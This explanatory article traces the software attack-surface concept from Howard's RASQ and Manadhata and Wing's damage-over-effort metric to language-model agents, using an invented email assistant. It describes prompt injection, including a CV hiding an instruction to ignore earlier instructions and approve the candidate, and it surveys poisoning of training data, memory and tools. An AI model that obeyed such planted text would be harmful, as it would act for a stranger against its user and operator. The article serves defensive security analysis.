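# The software attack surface concept and its application to neural networks

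## What an attack surface is, and the assistant used as the example

In computer security, a system's attack surface is the set of ways an adversary can enter it and cause damage. A web server that accepts requests from anyone on the internet has a larger attack surface than the same server behind a company firewall, although both run identical code. Software engineers use the concept to compare versions of a product and to decide what to switch off before they ship it. Its use has since spread to neural networks, particularly language models that read mail, browse the web and act on someone's behalf.

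The concept goes back to Michael Howard, a security program manager at Microsoft, whose group had just finished the final security audit of Windows Server 2003. In *Fending Off Future Attacks by Reducing Attack Surface*, Howard (2003) began with the problem that programmers can only defend against attacks they know about, while attackers keep inventing new ones. Programmers also make mistakes. Howard reproduced an email exchange in which a colleague, trying to prove that a function was safe, reserved five bytes of memory for a text of nearly ninety characters. Patches issued after release don't solve the problem either, because many customers never install them or don't know that they should.

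Howard proposed exposing less code. If a feature has a flaw that nobody has found yet, an attacker can't exploit it while the feature is off. A product should therefore ship with only the features it needs to be useful switched on. Howard recommended this in addition to code reviews and security tests.

Howard's follow-up article, *Attack Surface*, gives an example from early 2004, when Microsoft had to fix a flaw in PCT, a little-used encryption protocol from the years of US export restrictions on cryptography. The fix was critical for Windows 2000 web servers with encryption, which ran PCT by default. Windows Server 2003 contained the same flaw, but attackers could not reach it in a default installation because PCT was turned off.

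### Flaws, attacks and exposure

The PCT case depends on keeping a flaw apart from an attacker's access to it. Howard, Pincus and Wing, in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, borrowed three definitions for this purpose from an earlier report on trustworthy computing. A vulnerability is an error or weakness in how people designed, built or run a system. An attack is the means of exploiting it. A threat is an adversary who has both the motive and the ability to do so. (Usage varies on the last word. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, use "threat" for the harmful event and not for the adversary, so a reader of a security analysis should check which is meant.)

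Howard and colleagues also gave vulnerability a formal meaning. Take every sequence of steps that the system can actually perform, and remove every sequence that its designers intended:

Vul = Beh(Actual) − Beh(Intend)

Howard and colleagues use the example of a Windows component that displayed web content. Its designers meant it to display an object embedded in a page, but when the object was longer than 512 bytes, the component could instead run code hidden inside it. An attacker could deliver such an object through a web page or a formatted email, and Howard and colleagues describe these as two separate attacks on one vulnerability. Blocking the email route would have reduced the exposure without fixing the bug.

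One reason to measure exposure rather than count bugs is that an engineer can inspect exposure before anyone has found a flaw. Howard had asked many respected academics how to tell how much more secure a new version of a product was than the old one, and none of them knew. A count of known bugs omits those nobody has found, perhaps including the one an attacker will use, and it gives a trivial bug the same weight as a disastrous one. A count of published security bulletins ignores how a particular machine is set up, including whether its owner has installed the patch and whether the faulty feature is on.

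The size of an attack surface is also a limited measure, because software with a large one can still have excellent code. Howard compared software to banks, which will always attract robbers but don't all have weak vaults. Howard added that a developer could cheat the measure by routing many functions through a single point, which would then count only once, but hoped that developers wouldn't do this.

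### The parts of an attack surface in a mail server

An IMAP mail server stores people's mail and sends it to their phones and laptops on request. *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata, Tan and colleagues, 2007) analyzes two open-source IMAP servers, Courier and Cyrus, each with a little over 30,000 lines of relevant code. Most later work uses the paper's terms.

A channel is a way to connect to the system. Both servers open a network connection on port 143 and an encrypted one on port 993. Cyrus opens another on port 2000, where users edit their mail filters.

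An entry point is a function through which data enters a program from outside. The function that receives a login name is a direct entry point, and the function in the authentication module that it passes the name to is an indirect one. An exit point is a function that sends data out, for instance by writing to a log file.

Untrusted data items are stored data that both the attacker and the system can read or write. For a mail server, they include configuration files and mail files. An attacker who can alter one of these files doesn't have to connect to the server, because the server will read the file later. The data is called "untrusted" because it passes through storage that others may share, so the term applies even to a configuration file that an administrator trusts completely.

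Another factor is privilege, which is what a piece of code is allowed to do. An attacker who takes over a function gains its privilege. Manadhata and colleagues counted 56 entry and exit points in Courier that anyone can use before logging in and that run as root, the Unix account with control of the whole machine. Cyrus runs all its code under a special account that can open every user's mail but lacks root's control of the machine. Howard's follow-up article describes a flaw in a report viewer that let attackers read and delete files, but only read them where the viewer ran under a restricted account.

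Manadhata and colleagues later combined these parts into a formal metric, which weighs the damage each one allows against the effort of using it. Even without numbers, an analyst can work through the list item by item, because each item corresponds to something in the source code or on the running machine. An administrator can then close a port or lower an account's privilege without rewriting the rest of the system.

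### How a language model becomes a system

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called a weight. An algorithm sets the weights during training. In the main phase, it runs the network on enormous amounts of text, compares the network's prediction of the next word with the word that follows, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contrasts this with conventional software, where people write the instructions. Further training, known as fine-tuning, turns the text predictor into an assistant that answers questions and carries out requests.

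The model handles text as tokens, which can be words, fragments of words or single characters. Anthropic's *Glossary* puts a Claude token at about 3.5 characters of English. Before it answers, the model reads one sequence of tokens, called the context window. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists its contents as the developer's instructions, every message so far, documents, images, and the descriptions and results of any tools. The largest windows hold a million tokens, or about 3.5 million characters of English.

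The system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions, such as to be brief or never to discuss other customers. Both the system prompt and the user's input are written in plain language. According to IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?*, the application adds the user's input to the system prompt and feeds both to the model as a single command.

A model by itself only produces output such as text. To do anything else, it needs the ordinary software around it, called the harness. Cloudflare, which sells infrastructure for such systems, lists three usual jobs for the harness: building the prompt, calling the model and running the tools. A tool is a function outside the model, such as a web search or a command that sends mail. When the model writes a request for a tool in the agreed format, the harness runs the function, puts the result into the context window and calls the model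 again. It repeats this until the task is finished. People call the combination of model and harness an agent.

The terms "scaffold" and "harness" don't have settled meanings. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses them as synonyms, while Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "scaffolding" for the system prompt, tool descriptions and output format, and "harness" for the loop. The first, broader usage suits security work better because a mistake in assembling the prompt can do as much harm as a mistake in the loop.

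Most attacks on such systems are called jailbreaks or prompt injections. A jailbreak is an input, typically typed by a user, that makes a model break the rules its developers trained or told it to follow. A prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that the model wrongly treats as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate has hidden a line in their CV that tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the application. This is an indirect prompt injection because the candidate never touches the recruiter's system. The two categories overlap, since injected text can also aim to make the model break its rules.

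How much either attack matters depends on the harness. Natanzi and Tang point out that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot but dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. The model may make the same mistake in both cases, but only the agent turns it into an action.

### One network for every input

In a mail server, one piece of code checks the login name and another reads the configuration file. An analyst can study, restrict or delete either one without changing the other. A language model is not divided this way, because the system prompt, the user's request and a stranger's email all pass through the same weights. This is the central difficulty in applying the software concept to neural networks.

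Ordinary programs have confused data with instructions too. In SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of a database command into a web form, and the database executes it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the user's data to the database separately, so the database can never interpret the data as a command. David C argues that this works because a database treats the two differently. A language model has no such distinction and only predicts the next token. Marking some text as data, or training the model to give it less authority, makes an attack harder but doesn't create a boundary that the machine enforces. He concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection.

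*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) formalizes this complaint mathematically. A model first converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. The word "send" gets the same embedding whether the developer or a stranger wrote it, with no tag to identify the author. The network then updates its representation at each position with a weighted sum over the positions it can attend to, both trusted and untrusted. The model uses the resulting mixture to compute whether to call a tool.

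Suppose that someone tries to tell from such a representation alone whether its source was trusted. If the two kinds are equally common, the lowest achievable error rate is

error = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of representations lie: 0 if they have the same distribution, 1 if they never overlap. At a TV of 0.98, the best possible detector still mislabels one item in a hundred. Pant and colleagues combine this with the fact that training covers finitely many examples, while an attacker can phrase or encode the same content in endlessly many ways. They conclude that nothing inside the shared network can guarantee perfect protection.

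Instructions and data certainly overlap in raw embeddings, because they share a vocabulary. Deeper in the network, where position and context could mark where a text came from, Pant and colleagues assume some overlap but do not prove it. An error rate above zero can also be very small, and the theorem gives no figure for it in any real model. The theorem does not cover systems in which code outside the model decides which tools may run. It rules out only a guarantee from the model alone, of the kind that a parameterised query gives a database.

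The formal definition of a vulnerability is also hard to apply to a language model, because it subtracts intended behaviour from actual behaviour. Someone can write down the intended behaviour of a mail server, but a model learns its behaviour from examples, and no developer has a full statement of what it should do with every text it might receive.

### The email assistant

The example is an invented email assistant used by the office manager of a small building firm. A software company built it from a commercial language model and a harness with five tools, one each for reading messages in the manager's mailbox, opening attachments, fetching web pages, saving notes and sending email. The harness loads the saved notes into the context window at the start of each session, so the assistant remembers, for example, which suppliers the firm prefers. The assistant can send email from the manager's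 own address to any recipient the model names, and in this first version nobody approves a message before it is sent.

The manager receives 100 messages each working day, 60 of them from outside the firm. One morning a supplier sends a new quote, and the manager asks the assistant to compare it with the supplier's public price list and reply. When the model writes the reply, its context window holds about 20,000 tokens.

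| Text in the context window | Who wrote it | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt and tool descriptions | The software company | 2,000 |
| The request | The office manager | 40 |
| Saved notes | The assistant, in earlier sessions | 1,000 |
| The email | The supplier | 400 |
| The attached quote, with terms and conditions | The supplier | 12,000 |
| The price list on the web | The supplier | 4,600 |

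The software company and the manager wrote about a tenth of this text. The supplier wrote 85 percent of it.

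## How the attack surface of a program is measured

Microsoft's method for measuring a program's attack surface adds up the features that attackers have used in the past. A later method from Carnegie Mellon University starts from the program's code and scores each part by the damage it allows and the effort needed to reach it. Both methods are for comparing similar systems, such as two versions of Windows or two mail servers, and a score for one system means very little on its own.

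### The Relative Attack Surface Quotient

Howard's Relative Attack Surface Quotient (RASQ) counts "attack vectors", which here means kinds of feature that are likely to give an attacker an opportunity, such as an open network socket or an enabled guest account. Howard listed 17 of them for Windows. His co-authors then noticed that the list left out scripting engines, which attackers often use on the way to their real target, so the version in Howard and colleagues has 20.

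Every such feature on a running machine adds a fixed weight to the total.

| Group | Feature | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Channels | Open socket | 1.0 |
| | Endpoint for remote procedure calls | 0.9 |
| | Anonymous remote connections allowed | 0.9 |
| | Named pipe | 0.8 |
| Programs | Service | 0.4, plus 0.8 if it runs by default, plus 0.9 if it runs as administrator |
| | Web handler or web-server filter | 1.0 |
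| | Dynamic web page | 0.6 |
| Accounts and data | User account | 0.7, plus 0.9 for an administrator, plus 0.9 for a guest |
| | Web directory from which programs can run | 1.0 |
| | Shared folder, file or registry key that everyone fully controls | 0.9, 0.7 or 0.4 |
| Scripting | Each of three scripting technologies, for each of two applications that run it | 1.0 |

A named pipe, which lets programs exchange data, weighs less than a socket because attackers generally can't reach it over the internet. A service is a program that runs in the background. One that starts by default, runs as administrator and listens on one socket adds 0.4 + 0.8 + 0.9 + 1.0 = 3.1 to the total. Moving it to an ordinary account lowers this to 2.2, and disabling the service removes all 3.1.

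A developer can use the measure while still designing a program. Howard and colleagues imagine a developer who wants a server to open several hundred sockets at start-up because the design is simple and the server will respond faster. Even a crude calculation would show that this raises the score by several hundred, and the developer could then decide whether the faster response justifies the larger attack surface.

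Simple addition lets an engineer measure each group separately, but it ignores the connections between them. Suppose a machine has two services and one open socket, and only one of the services runs as administrator. The total is the same whichever service listens on the socket, although an attacker would much prefer it to be the one running as administrator. Howard and colleagues acknowledged this gap and others. For example, port 80 counts no more than any other socket, even though it is a well-known target because it carries web traffic, and a socket's count doesn't depend on how many protocols it carries or how complex they are.

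To check RASQ, they followed Microsoft's published instructions for locking down machines that run its web server, IIS. The steps include disabling services, deleting unneeded accounts and tightening permissions. The score for Windows NT 4.0 with IIS fell from 598.3 to 395.4, about a third, and the score for Windows 2000 fell from 342.2 to 305.1, or 11 percent. Some fall was inevitable, since the instructions remove things that RASQ counts. The more interesting result is that the locked-down machines escaped Code Red, a worm that spread through IIS in 2001.

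The total scores still rank the machines in the wrong order for that worm. Locked-down NT 4.0 scored 395.4 but was not affected. Windows 2000 as shipped scored lower, at 342.2, but it ran IIS by default, and the worm infected the machines of many users who didn't know they had a web server.

Howard and colleagues warned against drawing strong conclusions from the total. It combines counts of sockets, accounts and web pages, which have no common unit. A system with a hundred features of one kind and none of another can have the same total as a system with the reverse, even though the two are open to quite different attacks. Howard and colleagues considered it more precise to say that a system has fewer services running by default than to say that its RASQ is lower.

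A low score may also mean only that features are turned off when the product ships. As the owner turns them on, the system can become as exposed as its predecessor. But if 95 percent of owners never change the settings, the low score does describe most machines in use. They also called it a big mistake to compare the RASQ of Windows with that of Linux, because the two systems have different attack vectors and face different threats.

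### From a list to a definition

A more basic problem is that the list depends on the analyst's judgement. Someone has to decide that anonymous connections count and that an enabled guest account is worth 1.6, and an analyst who had studied other attacks might decide differently. In *An Attack Surface Metric*, Manadhata and Wing judged such measurements, including their own earlier measurement of Linux, to be based on intuition and hard to replicate. They replaced the list with a definition and gave the full version in a 2011 journal article with the same title.

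The definition divides a system's surroundings into a user, a data store such as the file system, and other programs. The user represents the attacker. A direct entry point is a function that receives data from any of these three sources, including as the result of a call to another program. Every function that the data then passes through is an indirect entry point. Exit points are defined the same way for data that leaves the system.

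The attack surface is a triple of sets, ⟨M, C, I⟩, where M contains the entry and exit points, C the channels and I the untrusted data items. This definition covers attacks that send data into the system or receive data from it. Manadhata and colleagues exclude side-channel attacks, such as learning a secret from a machine's power consumption.

Two attack surfaces can be compared as sets, without any weights. System A has a larger attack surface than system B if A has every entry point, exit point, channel and data item that B has, and at least one more of any kind. Theorem 1 of the 2011 article states that, in the same environment and with everything else equal, every attack possible on B is then possible on A. An attack on B is a sequence of steps that passes through some part of B's surface, and the attacker can repeat the sequence on A because A has all of B's parts.

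The theorem justifies reducing a program's attack surface, because a developer who deletes an entry point and changes nothing else can't make a new attack possible. But it applies only when one surface contains the other. Two mail servers by different programmers don't share their functions, and if a new version of a program drops ten functions and adds one, neither version's surface contains the other's. Manadhata and Wing needed a numerical measure to compare such surfaces.

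### Damage divided by effort

A plain count would give a function that runs as root the same importance as one that can barely read a file. Manadhata and colleagues therefore score each part of the surface by a ratio:

contribution = damage potential ÷ effort

Damage potential depends on a function's privilege, a channel's protocol or a data item's type. Type matters because a file can contain executable code and an entry in the Windows registry can't. For all three, effort depends on the access rights the attacker must first acquire, so a function that anyone can reach before logging in takes the least effort. The calculation doesn't include the attacker's time, skill or money. It includes only technical damage, such as gaining control of the machine, and not financial loss.

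In their 2011 article, Manadhata and Wing derive the sum of these ratios from ordinary risk estimation, which multiplies the probability of each bad event by its consequence and adds the results. For a function, this is the probability that it contains a flaw an attacker can exploit. Nobody can predict this well, so they set it to 1 for every function. This assumption is pessimistic for a mail server but may be close to the truth for a language model. With every probability at 1, only the ratios remain, so a carefully tested function and a sloppy one contribute equally if they have the same privilege and access rights.

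### Courier and Cyrus compared

Manadhata and colleagues tried the method on the two mail servers, Courier and Cyrus. They searched the C code for functions that call standard input or output routines, and treated those functions as direct entry or exit points. They also marked where each program changes its privilege and where it checks the user's identity, since anyone can reach the code that runs before the check. They counted a function once for each combination of privilege and access rights it can run with. They found the channels and files by running each server and watching what it opened, so they could have missed a file that a server opens only in unusual circumstances.

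They then ranked the levels and gave each a number. For damage potential, root gets 5, the special Cyrus account 4, and an ordinary logged-in user 3. For effort, administrator access rights get 4, a logged-in user's rights 3, and anonymous or unauthenticated access 1.

| Server | Code runs as | Who can reach it | Entry and exit points | Damage ÷ effort | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courier | root | Anyone | 45 | 5/1 | 225.00 |
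| Courier | root | Logged-in users | 31 | 5/3 | 51.67 |
| Courier | Logged-in user | Logged-in users | 141 | 3/3 | 141.00 |
| Cyrus | Cyrus account | Anyone | 33 | 4/1 | 132.00 |
| Cyrus | Cyrus account | Anonymous users | 33 | 4/1 | 132.00 |
| Cyrus | Cyrus account | Logged-in users | 33 | 4/3 | 44.00 |
| Cyrus | Cyrus account | Administrators | 35 | 4/4 | 35.00 |

Courier's functions score 417.67 in total, and Cyrus's score 343.00. More than half of Courier's score comes from 45 functions, about a fifth of its functions, that run as root and are open to anyone. If Courier's developers could run those 45 under an account worth 3, the functions would contribute 135, and Courier's total would fall to 327.67, which is lower than Cyrus's. The developers would not have to remove any functions.

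These figures cover direct entry and exit points only. The count of 56 for Courier's most exposed group, in the 2007 report, includes 11 indirect entry points as well. The authors had no tool that could trace all the indirect ones automatically, so both sets of figures are underestimates. (With the indirect points included, the 2007 report gives Courier a score of 522.00, but the terms it prints add up to 473.67.)

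Each server also has network channels open to anyone, which contribute 1 each, and one local channel that requires a logged-in account, which contributes 1/4. Courier has two open channels, and Cyrus has three because it has an extra port for mail filters. Files count once for reading and once for writing, and contribute more if more people can use them. The file total is 74/5 + 13/3 + 53/1 = 72.13 for Courier and 50/5 + 26/4 + 50/1 = 66.50 for Cyrus.

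| | Functions | Channels | Data items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courier | 417.67 | 2.25 | 72.13 |
| Cyrus | 343.00 | 3.25 | 66.50 |

Manadhata and colleagues don't add the three numbers together, which avoids RASQ's problem with units but means the administrator has to decide which kind of exposure matters most. An administrator who worries about the mail files, or about an attacker gaining higher privileges on the machine, should prefer Cyrus, while one who wants as few open channels as possible should prefer Courier.

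### How far the result depends on the weights

The analysts chose the values 5, 4 and 3 by their own judgement. Manadhata and colleagues tested how much this choice affects the scores of two file-transfer servers, ProFTPD and Wu-FTPD. With the original values, Wu-FTPD's functions scored 392.33 and ProFTPD's scored 312.99. They then held the lowest privilege at 3 and the lowest access right at 1, and varied the step between one level and the next from 1 to 20.

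The ranking changed with the size of the steps. Wu-FTPD still scored higher, 444.6 against 349.7, with privilege steps of 2 and access steps of 17, but ProFTPD scored higher, 1,785.3 against 1,672.1, with privilege steps of 17 and access steps of 6. ProFTPD runs some of its code under a special account that can open every file on the server, while much of Wu-FTPD's code has only an ordinary user's privilege. ProFTPD's score therefore rises relative to Wu-FTPD's as the privilege steps get larger.

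The ranking of the mail servers was more stable. Courier scored higher than Cyrus for almost every choice of weights, because it has 217 direct entry and exit points and Cyrus has 134. An analyst can therefore have some confidence in a ranking when one program has many more of these points than the other, but when the counts are close, the ranking may depend on the weights.

The paper recommends medium steps between privilege values and medium or large steps between access-rights values, so that neither attribute dominates the result. This doesn't make the numbers a more accurate measure of the damage attackers do. With medium privilege steps, the ranking of the two file-transfer servers still depends on the access values.

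### Evidence that the score reflects security

Manadhata and colleagues first sought support for the method by surveying 20 experienced Linux administrators, 15 of them at universities. Nearly all agreed that functions, channels and data are the right things to measure, and 14 agreed that the ratio indicates how likely attackers are to use something. Only nine thought that a channel's protocol indicates its damage potential, and only nine thought the same of a data item's type. Those who disagreed argued that the damage depends on the function that processes the data, and that a file and a cookie are equally attractive to an attacker. Their objection is reasonable, and accepting it would change the method little, because every channel and file in the mail-server calculation already has the same damage value. Still, the survey can only show that administrators find the method reasonable.

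The paper also examined 110 Microsoft security bulletins from January 2004 to February 2006. These yielded 202 observations, because many bulletins described several vulnerabilities or rated one vulnerability differently for different versions of Windows. All 202 mentioned a function, 170 a channel and 108 a data item. Severity ratings tended to be higher for vulnerabilities in code with higher privilege and lower for those that required greater access rights.

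The 202 observations are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Several can come from one bulletin, so they aren't independent, and a bulletin about faulty code will nearly always mention a function. Microsoft also bases its severity ratings on the impact of an exploit and the difficulty of carrying it out, which are the same things as damage potential and effort. The analysis therefore confirms that privilege and access rights match Microsoft's judgement of known flaws. It doesn't show whether programs with high scores have more flaws or suffer more attacks.

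In their 2011 article, which also covers business software from SAP, Manadhata and Wing tested the score against patches. If the score is a valid measure, fixing a vulnerability should usually lower it. The score fell for 8 of 12 relevant patches to Firefox and 7 of 10 to ProFTPD. These samples are small, and coin tosses would give a result at least as high about one time in five for Firefox and one time in six for ProFTPD.

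A more direct test compares scores with records of real vulnerabilities. Manadhata and Wing tried this with the two file-transfer servers and found that Wu-FTPD had both the larger attack surface and more entries in the vulnerability databases they checked. But with only two programs, the rankings have an even chance of matching by luck, and the order of these two servers' scores depends on the weights. They also planned to compare scores with attacks on honeypots, which are decoy machines that record what intruders do. According to the 2007 report, the steps of the method had been validated, but the resulting measurements had not.

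The better evidence for reducing an attack surface comes from individual cases. The Sasser worm exploited a flaw in a Windows interface that anyone could call on Windows 2000 and Windows XP. Microsoft had restricted the interface to local administrators in Windows Server 2003 while reducing its attack surface, and the worm didn't affect that version. Manadhata and colleagues give a similar account of the Zotob worm, which didn't affect Windows XP or Windows Server 2003. In both cases, the restriction helped even though the flaw was still in the code. These cases support raising the effort side of the ratio, but they don't test whether a total of 343 is safer than one of 418.

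### Whether exposed code has more vulnerabilities

Later researchers asked whether vulnerabilities cluster in the code that outsiders can reach. If they do, a map of the attack surface would at least show reviewers where to look.

In *Approximating Attack Surfaces with Stack Traces*, Theisen, Herzig and colleagues mapped the attack surface of Windows 8 from crash reports. A stack trace lists the chain of functions that led to a crash. If a user's activity caused the crash, a user could evidently reach those functions, so the researchers counted all of them as part of the attack surface. They excluded crashes caused by hardware failures. The approach needs no manual work and captures the indirect entry points that earlier measurements had largely missed.

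The resulting surface contained 48.4 percent of the system's binaries (compiled program files) and 94.6 percent of its known vulnerabilities. On average, a binary on the surface had about 19 times as many known vulnerabilities as one off it. Part of this gap may come from how the researchers gathered the data. Some of the traces came from Microsoft's fuzzing, in which testers feed a program malformed input to make it fail. Fuzzing also finds vulnerabilities, so the same crash that revealed a flaw could have put its binary on the surface.

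Theisen and colleagues also trained models to pick out vulnerable Windows binaries and source files from measurements such as size, complexity and amount of recent change. Limiting the models to the attack surface improved their predictions, but they still missed at least 90 percent of the vulnerable binaries and files. The share of vulnerable binaries they caught rose from 7 to 10 percent, and half of the binaries they flagged were vulnerable with or without the limit. For source files, the share caught rose from 2 to 5 percent, and the share of flagged files that were vulnerable rose from 50 to 69 percent.

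Munaiah and Meneely, in *Beyond the Attack Surface*, criticised the earlier metrics for measuring only a program's perimeter. A programmer can connect two unrelated parts of a program by adding a single call deep inside it, which may change the risk a great deal without changing the number of entry points. They compare this to a castle whose inner courtyard is dangerous because several passages meet there, however many gates the castle has.

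They therefore measured positions inside the program using a call graph, which maps which functions call which. One of their metrics is a function's average distance from the entry points. If one entry point is one call away and another is three, the distance is 2. Another metric simulates an attacker who starts at the surface, wanders from function to function, and sometimes starts over. It adapts PageRank, Google's algorithm for modeling a person following links around the web.

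The metrics were tested on 16 releases of FFmpeg, which converts video and audio, and 7 of Wireshark, which analyses network traffic. Functions that developers later fixed for a vulnerability lay closer to the surface than other functions in 15 of the FFmpeg releases and all of the Wireshark ones. One reason for caution is that people who hunt for vulnerabilities also start from the outside, so code near the surface probably gets more scrutiny and more of its flaws are recorded.

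Predicting which functions were vulnerable was harder. Munaiah and Meneely combined their metrics with the length of each function and the number of calls to and from it. The resulting model caught 55 percent of the vulnerable functions in FFmpeg and 60 percent in Wireshark. Only 1.6 percent of the functions it flagged in FFmpeg and 3.3 percent in Wireshark were vulnerable, so a reviewer of FFmpeg would have to read about 64 flagged functions to find one that needed a fix.

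That is still an improvement, because only 0.67 percent of the functions in FFmpeg are vulnerable. A simpler model that used only length and calls reached 1.1 percent in FFmpeg and 2.5 percent in Wireshark, but it caught more of the vulnerable functions in FFmpeg, 72 percent. Distance from the surface gives information about risk that length and calls don't, but someone with a limited budget for code review could reasonably start with the long functions.

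### One term with several meanings

The Windows 8 researchers counted binaries that appeared in crash reports, while Manadhata and Wing counted functions, channels and data items. Both called the result an attack surface. In *Attack Surface Definitions*, Theisen, Munaiah and colleagues (2018) studied how common such differences are. They collected 644 works that use the term, from searches in mid-2016, and found that 459, or 71 percent, neither defined it nor cited a definition. Another 86 cited a definition, and 48 gave their own. The other 51 were irrelevant, and excluding them raises the share without a definition to 77 percent.

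Nineteen of the works with definitions had at least one citation. The reviewers sorted the definitions in these into six themes.

| Theme | What the attack surface consists of |
|---|---|
| Methods | The system's functions, channels and data |
| Adversaries | The ways in which an attacker could cause damage |
| Flows | The paths of data and control through the system |
| Features | A list of exposed features, such as open ports and running services |
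| Barriers | The defences, such as firewalls and security policies |
| Reachable vulnerabilities | The flaws that outsiders can reach |

The choice of definition can change which of two systems has the larger attack surface. If one Windows machine has 50 running services and no flaws, and another has 30 services and one flaw that outsiders can reach, the first has the larger attack surface under the features definition but none under the reachable-vulnerabilities definition. The reachable-vulnerabilities definition also loses the main advantage of Howard's idea, because an engineer can't apply it until someone has found a flaw. Under the barriers definition, adding a firewall would presumably make the attack surface bigger, which is the opposite of what most engineers mean by the term.

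Theisen and colleagues regard the definition by Howard, Pincus and Wing as the standard one, but advise people to choose whichever theme fits their field and to state their choice. The meaning of a claim that a product has "reduced its attack surface" therefore depends on what its maker counted. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology defines the term as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. An analyst who uses that definition has to decide where the boundary is before listing any points.

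## Drawing the boundary and listing a deployed model's entry points

An analyst of the email assistant can choose among three boundaries. The narrowest includes only the model's weights. A wider one adds the harness, including its tools and saved notes. The widest also includes every step in making the model, from collecting the training text to delivering the finished weights. Each boundary gives a different list of entry points, so the choice should depend on the question the analyst wants to answer.

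### Three boundaries and the questions they suit

If the boundary is drawn around the weights, the only entry point is the sequence of tokens that the model reads. This boundary is enough for comparing how well two models resist jailbreaks, or for studying what someone can learn about a model's training data by querying it. It is too narrow for analyzing an attack by email, because the mailbox is outside it.

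The software company and the building firm want to know what a stranger could make the assistant do, so they need to draw the boundary around the model and harness. Natanzi and Tang draw roughly the same boundary around a language-model system, but they also include monitoring software and the people who operate the system. With that boundary, an employee who can read the logs or change the settings counts as a possible attacker.

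The widest boundary suits a buyer who wants to know whether someone could have tampered with the model before it arrived. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) took this view in *SoK*, at a time when earlier threat models had treated learning algorithms in isolation. They divided a running system's work into four steps: collecting input from sensors or stored data, converting the input into a form the model can use, computing an output, and passing the output to something that acts on it. In a self-driving car, a camera films the road, software extracts the pixels, the model classifies them as a stop sign, and the car brakes. An attacker can interfere at any of these steps.

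Papernot and colleagues described the collection of training data as another attack surface, because someone who can alter the examples can influence what the model learns. Some systems, such as certain spam filters, keep learning while in use, and an attacker can gradually change their behavior by sending them crafted messages.

They also treated the attack surface as separate from the attacker's strength. An insider who knows a network-intrusion detector's model is more dangerous than an eavesdropper who sees only the network traffic, but the detector has the same attack surface in both cases. An analyst therefore shouldn't drop an entry point from the list just because the likely attacker seems unskilled.

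The four steps fit the email assistant quite well, but Papernot and colleagues mostly discussed classifiers, which choose from a fixed set of labels. An attacker who fools the assistant may be able to choose an email's recipient and wording, rather than just cause a wrong label.

Natanzi and Tang divide the language model pipeline into eight stages. Data collection, pretraining, further training and packaging come before anyone uses the model. Retrieval and memory, prompting, tool use, and maintenance come afterwards. They point out that "poisoning" is too vague unless the writer names the stage, because an attacker can poison training text, a tool description or a saved memory.

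A complete list for the widest boundary is hard to compile. Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, collected 3,859 applications from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and tried to trace what each one depended on. Software libraries were relatively easy to identify because developers list them in a file. But developers named the models in only 2,008 of the applications and directly mentioned the datasets in only 308. Of the models themselves, 42.8 percent relied on other models.

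The company behind the email assistant uses a commercial model, so it probably can't inspect the training data. It can analyze the model and harness on its own and ask its supplier about the earlier stages.

### What the standard classifications cover

Three widely used classifications can help an analyst check a list for gaps, although none of them is itself a list of entry points.

NIST (2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts attacks by the stage of learning and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. The capabilities, which come closest to entry points, include control over training data, the model's parameters, the source code or the inputs at run time, and the ability to send queries. For generative models, the taxonomy covers poisoning, direct prompting and indirect prompt injection. It excludes conventional attacks on the surrounding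 platform, which other classifications cover, so an analyst who relied on it alone could miss a bug in the program that opens attachments.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, ranks the ten most serious risks for language-model applications. In the newest edition, OWASP (2026) keeps prompt injection in first place. That item covers nearly every way for hostile text to reach a running model. Supply-chain risk and data poisoning, which rank fourth and fifth, cover the stages before the model runs. Misinformation, which ranks seventh, doesn't require an attacker.

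The ranking gives three quarters of the weight to a vote by practitioners and one quarter to a set of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). Ranked by incidents alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation that developers work so hard to prevent prompt injection that few clean exploits reach the databases. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if attacks were rare or victims seldom reported them.

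OWASP now has a separate list for agents, which treats the model as an actor with tools and memory. The email assistant needs both this list and the main one, which treats the model as a component of an application.

ATLAS, a knowledge base of attackers' methods run by the US non-profit MITRE, has 16 tactics and 101 techniques in its May 2026 release (MITRE, 2026). *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that one project with industry contributed more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. A new technique doesn't necessarily mean a new entry point. If an assistant's code stays the same, so do its entry points, though its developers may learn from a new ATLAS release about another way to attack one of them.

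### Who can write to each entry point

To make the list, an analyst can trace each piece of data back to the people who can write it. For a typical deployed model, this gives the following entry points besides the chat prompt.

| Entry point | Who can write to it | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The developer, and anyone who can alter the developer's code | Context window |
| Files, images and audio | Whoever made the file | Context window |
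| Retrieved web pages | The site's owner, and often any visitor who can post a comment | Context window |
| Tool results | Whoever supplies the data that the tool returns | Context window |
| Tool descriptions | The tool's publisher | Context window |
| Saved memory | The model, and through it anyone whose text it reads | Context window, in later sessions |
| Other agents' messages | Those agents, and anyone whose text they read | Context window |
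| Fine-tuning interface | Customers, and anyone who supplies their examples | Weights |
| Training data | Anyone whose text the developer collects | Weights |
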